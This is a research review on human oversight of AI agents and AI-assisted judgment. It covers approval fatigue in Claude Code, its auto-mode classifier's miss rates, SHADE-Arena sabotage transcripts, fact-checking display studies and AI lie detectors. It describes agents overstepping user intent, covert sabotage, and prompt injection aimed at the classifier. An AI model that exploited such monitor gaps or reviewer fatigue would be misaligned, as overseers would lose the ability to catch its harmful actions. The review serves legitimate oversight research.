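The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue* in its March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Hospitals know a similar problem as alert fatigue. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones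 who read them least carefully from the start.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it's unclear whether they caught few dangerous ones because they couldn't recognise the danger or because they approved almost everything. A rough estimate suggests that both contributed. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in normal work. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, a strong bias toward approval. Telling such testers to be stricter would not help much. With the same d′ and no bias, they would block about 65% of the dangerous commands but also refuse about 35% of the harmless ones, which is too many for normal work.

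Independent surveys also find a lot of inattentive approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was similar for developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and for the rest (67%). It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%), and heavier use of agents did not explain the gap. These figures are self-reported, and "often" could mean anything from a few prompts a week to nearly all of them.

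A long record of approvals can also be a poor guide to what a user wants to allow. Many tools let a user turn one approval into a standing rule, and Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have ever switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that learned from such approvals would give the agent more freedom because the user had stopped reading the requests.

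### Why people refuse plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a written plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users refuse 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. People who click through commands are evidently still willing to refuse the agent in other situations.

The contrast suggests that what people see affects how closely they look. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so a user can compare it with what they wanted. A shell command shows one step, often without its purpose. The user's choice is also narrow. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, when the web agent called people back to approve an action, they wanted to be able to suggest an alternative as well as accept or refuse. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting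 the whole approach.

But plans and prompts differ in more than presentation. A plan can be safe and still be a bad way to do the job, and people may refuse it just to ask for a revision. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Plans give people more occasions to object for the first reason. People who ask to see plans may also be more careful than the average user.

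A 3% refusal rate is not necessarily too low either. If one command in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about danger would refuse 0.2% of them. The testers' performance is evidence of poor review because they should have refused every swapped command, but nobody knows how many of the plans and prompts in normal use deserved refusal. To isolate the effect of presentation, researchers would have to show one group a raw command and another group a description of the same command's consequences.

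### From a stream of prompts to a rare alert

Auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without any check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage, which is instructed to lean toward blocking, gives a quick yes or no without written reasoning. Actions it allows go ahead. For the rest, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

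The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, mainly because a web page or file could contain instructions meant to manipulate the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, adding both back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

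In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for each stage. On 10,000 actual tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together would have blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than its user intended while trying to help. With so few actions, the true miss rate of the full system could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

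The extra reasoning in the second stage seems to make the classifier more accurate as well as more permissive. By the usual formula, d′ rises from about 2.9 after the first stage to 3.6 after the second. Suppose the classifier checks 10,000 commands, 20 of them dangerous. The first stage alone would flag about 19 of the dangerous ones and 848 harmless ones. The full system would flag about 17 and 40, which raises the precision from 2% to 29%. If a person had to check every flag, the full system would save them from reading more than 800 harmless commands but would miss about two more dangerous ones.

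In practice, the user sees even fewer, because a blocked command normally goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user for approval. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Instead of a stream of prompts, the user now gets a threshold alert, which usually takes more than one suspicious action to trigger.

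False alarms do little harm under this arrangement, because an agent can usually recover from a wrongly blocked command without interrupting anyone. But the user may also never be asked about a serious attempt. If the classifier had blocked the agent's attempt to open the password file, and the agent had then fixed the build properly, the engineer would have had nothing to approve. A company that wants to know how often its agents try to take access keys would therefore still need to review the transcripts.

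The classifier's typical mistake also suggests that users could help more by confirming what they intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Users know better than any classifier what they meant, so an alert could describe the irreversible step and let them confirm whether they intended it. Such alerts would bring back some of the prompts that auto mode removes, and whether people would read them is an open question.

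### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and fewer interruptions make the product more attractive. The company designed the study and published the results itself, in an article announcing the new default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people get tired of confirming actions. But he points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

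The testers had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a test environment were destroyed. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more attentive, and a developer with a deadline may be in more of a hurry than someone paid by a research vendor. The 13.6% figure could be too high or too low for real work, though it would have to be very wrong to close the gap with 89%.

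The 89% applies only to commands chosen for being clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up stale jobs without naming them, and found that it missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it evaluated. The March test of overeager actions cannot show whether people or the classifier handle subtle cases better, because Anthropic collected some of the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had already caught and refused them.

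Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session, and 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would change if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

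Anthropic advises users to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production systems. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for somebody who carefully checks every action. Both statements may be right, but the advice depends on careful reviewers, who were rare among the testers. The study did not test people who turn on manual approval for one risky hour, with few prompts and a good reason to read them, and they may do much better than 13.6%.

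The study's biggest gap on output formats is that it tested people and the classifier separately, so no testers saw the classifier's verdict before deciding. A warning on the dangerous prompt might have raised the testers' detection rate close to the classifier's 89%, or they might have clicked through the warning as they did the command.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent participants the other ten, including all seven oversteps. This raised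 the share of prompts that deserved refusal from 39% to 70%.

People did not become more suspicious as a result. They blocked 59.6% of the oversteps when they saw every action and 53.9% when they saw only the actions the model selected, a difference that could be due to chance. Alarm research suggests that people would comply more with an alarm that is right more often. But the participants saw at most 18 prompts, so they had little time to learn how good the selection was, and the prompts described the action without recommending a decision. Without an explanation, a prompt from a selective monitor may look like any other prompt.

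A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were then asked about. They blocked only about 40% of the oversteps overall, yet felt no less in control than the other groups.

Yan's participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, which fits the idea that raw commands are part of the problem. Participants also saw fewer prompts, and more of them deserved refusal. Many of the oversteps were ordinary favours rather than dangers. For example, nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

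### Faster checks that miss the same errors

Clearer prompts might not solve the problem. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which looked at a web agent's ordinary mistakes, a new display made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. The twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company, each judged four answers with the agent's existing log and four with the new display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and tasks, set a soft limit of five minutes per answer, and let participants check answers on the web.

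The new display linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a red cross that the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark that the answer was unknown. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old log. Overall, 37 of 48 judgments (77.1%) were correct with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the old log.

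The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display and missed 11. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old log and none with the new display, which accounts for the two extra correct judgments. So the new display may have reduced false rejections, but it did not help participants catch more errors. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.64 with the old log. With twelve participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

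The check marks may explain some of the misplaced confidence, and the researchers suspect this too. They prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green mark even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Each mark was in effect a small verdict of "clear", and some were false. One participant remarked that the marks made the system look completely certain. The researchers did not test a version that kept the links to the evidence but left out the marks.

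## Fact-checkers shown labels, confidence scores or evidence

Google DeepMind has tested a fact-checking display that shows the AI's evidence but not its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, kept the underlying AI the same and varied how much of its output people saw. This separates the form of the AI's report from its quality more cleanly than any other study covered so far. Because participants were checking facts rather than overseeing agents, the study can't show how well people would recognise a misbehaving agent.

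### One AI and ten displays

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. A version of Gemini trained for fact-checking checked the same sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and judged the sentence as a whole.

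To get a confidence score, the researchers ran this AI 50 times on each sentence and discarded the badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average. The AI's judgment was the majority answer, and its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that answer. If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%. Because there were only two possible judgments, confidence could not fall below 50%. The scores were fairly well calibrated.

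The AI was right about 87.7% of all the sentences, and individual people recruited online were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The main comparison of displays uses these 280 sentences.

Ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each, rated low-confidence sentences. Everyone could do their own research online. The groups differed in what they saw from the AI:

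- One group saw nothing.
- One saw the AI's searches and the results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, which is an evidence-only display.
- Six saw some combination of the AI's reasoning, its judgment and its confidence, from the bare judgment up to the full output.
- One saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

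### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

People without help correctly judged 67.3% of the 280 sentences. (One caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3% three times, and only 67.3% fits the breakdown below.) The evidence-only display raised this to 73.3% and was the only display significantly better than no help. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the two opposing outputs.

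| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The "about 45%" follows from the other two figures in its row. When the AI was right, its reasoning and judgments helped people more than the evidence alone did. With the confidence score added, people were right on 84% of those sentences. But when the AI was wrong, seeing its reasoning and judgments, with or without the score, made people significantly less accurate than they would have been without help. With the display in the third row, people judged about 25 more sentences correctly where the AI was right and about 18 fewer where it was wrong.

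The evidence-only display helped in the first case and did no detectable harm in the second. One possible reason is that the AI often found good sources and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues note that they sorted the sentences by the AI's final judgment, not the quality of its evidence. The study therefore can't show what happens when the quotations themselves mislead. A monitor could easily cause this by choosing the wrong lines from a long transcript.

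Which display is best depends on how often the AI is right about the cases people see. When the AI was right, people did 6.7 percentage points better with the fuller display in the table than with the evidence-only display. When it was wrong, they did about 19 points worse. If people kept behaving this way, the fuller display would be better overall once the AI was right on more than roughly 74% of cases. It was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences. In the copied-key example, only one alert in ten was correct even at the stricter cutoff. If transcript reviewers responded as these fact-checkers did, which nobody has tested, showing them reasoning that argued for each alert would do a lot of harm.

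The finding that reasoning and judgments do harm is better supported than the finding that evidence helps. The harm was large, and the chance of seeing such a difference if the display had no effect (the *p-value*) was below 0.001. The p-value for the overall benefit of evidence was 0.023, which is less convincing when researchers compare nine displays with the same baseline. The evidence-only display was significantly better than only two of the others, the opposing outputs and the judgment with a confidence score.

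Evidence also takes time to read. People worked more slowly with any of the displays than without help, and bare search results slowed them the most. A company with a fixed review budget would therefore review fewer cases, which would offset some of the gain in accuracy.

In a further test, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Without help, they did better on the sentences that the AI had misjudged, with 67.1% right instead of 61.4%. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still over-relied on them despite the bonus.

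### Does a confidence score make a verdict more persuasive?

Two of the displays, the AI's judgment alone and the judgment with a confidence score, closely resemble outputs that a monitor might give. On sentences that the AI had misjudged, the judgment with a score significantly reduced people's accuracy, while the judgment alone did not. Jain and colleagues conclude that people tend to over-rely on a judgment when it comes with another piece of information. A designer might infer that adding a score to a judgment makes reviewers perform worse.

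The study expresses each effect as a change in log-odds compared with people who had no help. The judgment with a confidence score had a change of −0.356, with a p-value of 0.042, which is just below the usual limit of 0.05. The displays without a significant effect, including the judgment alone, had changes between −0.172 and −0.343 and p-values above 0.054. Changes of −0.343 and −0.356 are practically the same, because either would reduce accuracy from 61.5% to about 53%. The results therefore don't establish that adding a confidence score to the judgment reduced accuracy further.

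Even if the judgment alone had the mildest effect in that range, the gap between the two displays would be only 0.18, or about one standard error. Researchers usually require about two standard errors to call a difference significant. The paper does not report a direct comparison of the two displays, which would be needed to tell whether the score adds to over-reliance.

However, the low confidence scores evidently did not make participants discount the AI's verdicts enough. The score was 62% or lower on all 280 sentences, and the display labelled it "low", so participants could see that the AI was not much better than a coin toss. A person who is right two-thirds of the time should follow such an AI only when they are even less sure of their own answer.

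### Sending people only the doubtful cases

The 280 sentences were also part of a larger arrangement, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. The accuracy of such routing follows from a short formula:

accuracy with routing = AI's overall accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on it)

The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total. In the first round of the study, people worked without help, and their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these sentences. The combined accuracy was therefore 87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 89.3%. In a later round, people saw the evidence-only display. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the same sentences, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

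The last two points did not come from evidence alone. The later round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had practised. Individuals with the evidence were right 75.1% of the time, and taking a majority vote among several raters added more than nine points, compared with the six that evidence had added in the comparison of displays. A company that wants better decisions on its hardest cases might gain more from additional reviewers than from a better display. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should.

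The final round tested practised raters with and without help. Without help, individuals were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate, and the fullest display, with reasoning, judgments and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. Routing still helped, but adding evidence raised its accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.5%. Most professional reviewers will have had far more practice than these raters, so a display that helps newcomers may not help them, or may make them less accurate.

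Routing by confidence would be dangerous in a search for rare misbehaviour. The session with the copied key had a 4% probability of being bad, so the system would treat it as 96% certain to be harmless and clear it without human review. The fact-checking study counted both kinds of error equally, but a company looking for a few bad sessions among thousands would have to count a miss as much more serious than an unnecessary review.

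### A harder and more varied test

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 follow-up led by one of the DeepMind researchers, found almost no benefit from routing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and transcripts of deceptive AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and 420 people answered items without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers left out one set of questions that the AI nearly always got right, and tested routing on 952 of the remaining items.

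The AI was right on 68.9% of these, a majority vote of people on 49.9%, and the best routing method on 69.3%. The routing method's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four items. Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it could easily be noise.

They partly blame the AI's confidence, which they say did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for routing. That is true of the deception tasks, where the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance, but across the whole collection it was about 0.81, which is fairly good. The formula for routing suggests another reason, which is that low confidence picked out questions that were hard for everyone. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and a majority vote of people 35.2%, so sending those items to people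 did not improve accuracy. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%.

The deception tasks are the closest to reviewing agents. In one set, SHADE-Arena, an agent does ordinary office work and may also be secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Participants judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. The AI was right on 57.8% of the test transcripts and the human majority on 42.2%. About two-thirds of the transcripts in the set contained successful sabotage, so answering "suspicious" every time would have been more accurate than either.

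Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right, though. The researchers counted a transcript as harmless if the agent had finished its official task but not the harmful one. A transcript in which the agent tried to do harm and failed would therefore count as harmless, and a reviewer who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong.

People and the AI disagreed on 60% of these transcripts, and they seemed to notice different things. People recognised familiar kinds of fraud and inappropriate emails, while the AI caught actions that did not match the instructions, such as a wrong amount of money in a routine operation. Combining their judgments could work well in principle, but the AI's confidence did not indicate which of them to believe.

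### Two suggestions instead of one

Xu and colleagues also tested a display that lists the AI's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. On the 122 low-confidence items, it raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from items the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the AI had answered wrongly, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

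People gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching errors. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time (presumably when the AI's second choice was correct), and those who rejected it were right 29% of the time.

The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but by DeepMind's measure there was none, because the two suggestions did not make people less accurate than they were without help, even on items the AI got wrong. The contrast between the two gains also has the same statistical weakness as the finding about confidence scores. One gain was a significant 17.4 points and the other a non-significant 5.3, but the difference of about 12 points has a standard error of about seven, so it is only suggestive.

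The order of the suggestions seems to have mattered. On some of the science questions and puzzles, the second suggestion was often correct, but participants had apparently settled on the first. Reviewers given a ranked shortlist of transcripts might similarly take the lower entries less seriously, although reviewing transcripts is a different task from choosing between two answers to one question.

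Another display in the same study broke each question into smaller ones and asked people only about those where the AI was unsure. This helped with some questions that require several facts, but it failed on all 17 low-confidence deception items. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The system split the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A monitor that organises its report around an agent's official task could hide misbehaviour from a reviewer in the same way.

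### The case for showing the probability

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also studied fact-checking, and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict DeepMind's. Their participants judged whether statements were true with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's exact probability.

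The argument depends on a curve, V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that it is true. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. When the AI was confident, V(x) was clearly lower than this, so people would have done better by following the AI.

People under-responded to the AI mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. (An earlier study of radiologists who received probabilities attributed under-response to doubts about the AI instead.) People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information.

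The shape of V(x) determines whether the AI should reveal its exact probability. Suppose half of the statements have a probability of 0.5 and half have 0.9. If the AI reveals each statement's probability, people's average accuracy is halfway between V(0.5) and V(0.9). If it sends the same message for both, people can infer only the average probability of 0.7, and their accuracy is V(0.7). The measured curve was convex (it bends upward), so V(0.7) is below the halfway point and it's better to reveal the exact probabilities. If people had reduced their effort enough when the AI was confident, the curve could have bent downward, and a less precise message would have been better.

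Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies in a second experiment, and the accuracy they had predicted for each was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. When people had to make every decision, showing them the probabilities was significantly better than showing nothing. A "stoplight" policy that showed only one of three possible probabilities did about as well as showing the exact values. This suggests that monitors that can produce only coarse scores may still be useful to reviewers, at least in tasks where both possible answers are common.

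The conflict with DeepMind's study is smaller than it looks, because "full disclosure" means different things in the two studies. The economists use it to mean revealing an exact probability instead of a vaguer one or none. They did not test DeepMind's evidence-only display, which shows people the AI's sources instead of its conclusion, so it could be better than all the policies they compared.

The two studies also largely agree about uncertain cases. In the economists' study, when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest made no statistically detectable difference compared with hiding them. DeepMind likewise found no significant overall change on low-confidence sentences when people saw the AI's judgment, with or without its confidence. The economists estimate that their policy performs best, but by a negligible margin.

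DeepMind found that showing people the AI's judgment made them less accurate on the sentences it misjudged. This drop doesn't prove that they trusted the AI too much, because even someone who gave a judgment with 60% confidence exactly the weight it deserved would sometimes let it tip a close decision the wrong way. Disclosing the judgment could still be best on average. DeepMind's evidence-only display stands out because it improved average accuracy without such a drop.

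The economists also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would send people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

### Arguments for both answers

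If a single verdict sways people too much, a display could instead present arguments for both sides. DeepMind tested such a display, which neither helped people when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, possibly because they ignored it. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the AI had not been trained to argue for an assigned side.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found slightly more encouraging results. The researchers gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a chatbot they knew was usually right, and then gave a final answer. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI, asked directly, would answer exactly three of each person's four correctly.

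People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the AI alone. The arguments did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy. People who read them were more accurate on the questions that the AI got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. In 20 of the 72 conversations where a person overcame the AI's earlier wrong answer, the chatbot had argued for the right answer in that conversation.

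Reading the arguments also reduced the AI's influence on people's answers. A source that is right three times out of four should multiply the odds of its answer by three, a change of about 1.1 in log-odds. People who had not read the arguments moved by 1.60 on average, and people who had read them moved by 1.07, almost exactly the ideal amount. But that average can include people who moved too far and others who moved too little. The group that read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, because the AI was usually right and the other group deferred to it more confidently.

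To argue both sides, a monitor would write the best innocent explanation next to each flag. This might protect harmless users and systems from reviewers who accept every flag, but it would also give reviewers a ready-made excuse to dismiss a real problem. Neither study measured this trade-off for rare events.

### Evidence that arrives with a verdict

DeepMind's evidence-only group did not see the AI's conclusion. Many products show the verdict first and include evidence so that people can check the verdict. Seeing the verdict first may change how they read the evidence.

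In their second study, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half the participants also received AI-written questions to guide their research. This research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's argument.

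The lists of questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI-written questions were likely to give a non-expert useful guidance. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI output also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study. That group is too small to prove much, but its results give no sign that starting from the AI's answer helped.

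People read evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty. For each claim, they could open two source documents on the same page with one click. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to evidence on other websites, between 10% and 28% of people followed the links.

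Participants who got a written explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. Between 55% and 57% of them opened both documents for every claim, compared with 83% of those who got no explanation. If a monitor adds a fluent summary to the relevant lines of a transcript, reviewers may therefore read fewer of those lines.

Participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. They used it 73.4% of the time when it was correct and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of about 1.0. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Everyone saw the verdict and the certainty, so the study can't show how people would have done with the evidence alone. In early trials, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict. Warren and colleagues then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a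 five-minute limit.

The AI's certainty score influenced participants even though it didn't indicate whether the AI was right. The researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. Participants still used its verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5% of the time when it was low, although they could click once to open documents that could have helped them check it.

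## People's responses to an AI that accuses someone of lying

In the fact-checking studies, nobody suffered if a participant wrongly marked a sentence as inaccurate. But a report of misbehaviour is an accusation, and people may treat it differently from a report that all is well. Lie detection is a convenient way to test this, because each verdict either accuses or clears somebody. People are usually no better than chance at spotting lies, and they tend to believe what they hear. *Truth-default theory* holds that they assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. They also have a reason to avoid accusing anyone, since a false accusation can hurt both the accused and the accuser.

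Two experiments seem to conflict on how an AI's verdict affects people's reluctance to accuse others of lying. In one, people resisted the AI's accusations, but in the other, accusations rose by more than half once people saw an algorithm's verdict.

### An invented lie detector

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, recruited 493 people online and kept the 373 who passed their attention checks. Each participant read ten short accounts of personal experiences, such as an operation or a car accident, half of which contained lies. Each account came with a possible motive for lying, such as a larger insurance payment. Participants also saw verdicts supposedly from an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up these verdicts so that they were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

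The AI's verdict appeared as a mark on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), with marks near zero for undecided cases. Participants answered on an identical slider whose marker started at zero. Loconte and colleagues sorted the AI's scores into five bands of confidence, from "indecisive" (less than 10 points from zero) to "very confident" (40 to 50 points from zero). They then subtracted the AI's score from the participant's answer, so a positive difference means that the participant rated the account as more truthful than the AI did.

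| AI's confidence | "Lie", 89% AI | "Lie", 54% AI | "Truth", 89% AI | "Truth", 54% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | +7.9 | +5.8 | +8.2 | +6.1 |
| Poorly confident | +11.6 | +15.9 | +4.6 | +0.1 |
| Moderately confident | +14.9 | +21.0 | −3.7 | −10.2 |
| Confident | +25.2 | +27.2 | −8.5 | −12.1 |
| Very confident | +26.4 | +39.5 | −15.1 | −22.6 |

The more confident either AI was in an accusation, the further participants departed from it. The researchers had expected people to stay closer to a confident verdict from an accurate AI. Participants moved accusations 19.4 points towards the truth and clearing verdicts 5.3 points towards a lie, a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. From the lowest confidence band to the highest, the average departure shifted by 0.63 standard deviations for accusations and 0.55 for clearing verdicts. The AI's accuracy had a smaller effect. Participants moved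 accusations by 21.8 points with the weak AI and 17.0 with the accurate one, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations.

The gap of 0.55 overstates how differently people treated the two verdicts. Someone who moved every verdict 12 points towards the middle would treat both alike and still produce a large gap, between +12 and −12. When Loconte and colleagues ignored the direction of the moves, people had moved accusations 8.1 points further than they moved clearing verdicts, a modest difference of 0.23 standard deviations.

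### Did people really reject the confident accusations?

The gap between participants' ratings and the AI's grows as the AI's accusation becomes more confident, partly because a more confident accusation is closer to the end of the scale. On a scale from 0 (lie) to 100 (truth), an indecisive accusation is at about 45 and a very confident one at about 5. A participant who ignored the AI and always answered 55 would differ from the indecisive accusation by 10 points and from the very confident one by 50.

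Adding the average departure to the middle of each band gives a rough estimate of participants' answers. With the accurate AI, their answers fell from about 53 for an indecisive accusation to 31 for a very confident one. With the weak AI, they fell from about 51 to 45. People therefore became more suspicious as the AI's confidence rose, but their answers changed less than the AI's score did. Most of them also did not reverse the verdict. An answer had to differ from the AI's score by at least 40 points to turn a very confident accusation into a clearance, and half of the answers differed by no more than 20 points with the accurate AI or 31 with the weak one.

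Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that people rejected even accurate suggestions when the AI expressed low confidence in them.

Whether participants were wrong to doubt the AI depends on which AI they had. The researchers assigned the confidence scores at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than an indecisive one, though participants could not know this. When the weak AI accused someone of lying, the chance that the account was true was 46%, and participants' average answer to a very confident accusation was close to that, at about 45. They were too trusting when the same AI confidently cleared someone, answering about 72 when the true chance was 54%. "Incorrectly reject" better describes how participants responded to the accurate AI. When it accused someone, the chance that the account was true was 11%, but participants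 answered 31.

With the accurate AI, participants reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone, so they would have done better by copying its scores. With the weak AI, they reached 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Overconfidence probably contributed to participants' doing worse than the accurate AI. Even those with this AI (89%) rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, and people who rated themselves more highly deviated more from the AI's scores (a correlation of 0.34).

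### Judges who could overrule the machine

People resisted accusations more strongly in an earlier experiment. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) used a real algorithm that was right about 69% of statements on people's plans for the coming week. They paid 586 judges a small bonus for each correct answer. Some judges received a slider already set to the algorithm's score and could move it anywhere. These judges caught 25% of the lies, compared with 24% for judges who never saw the score and 76% for the algorithm alone, so the slider's starting position apparently did not anchor their judgments.

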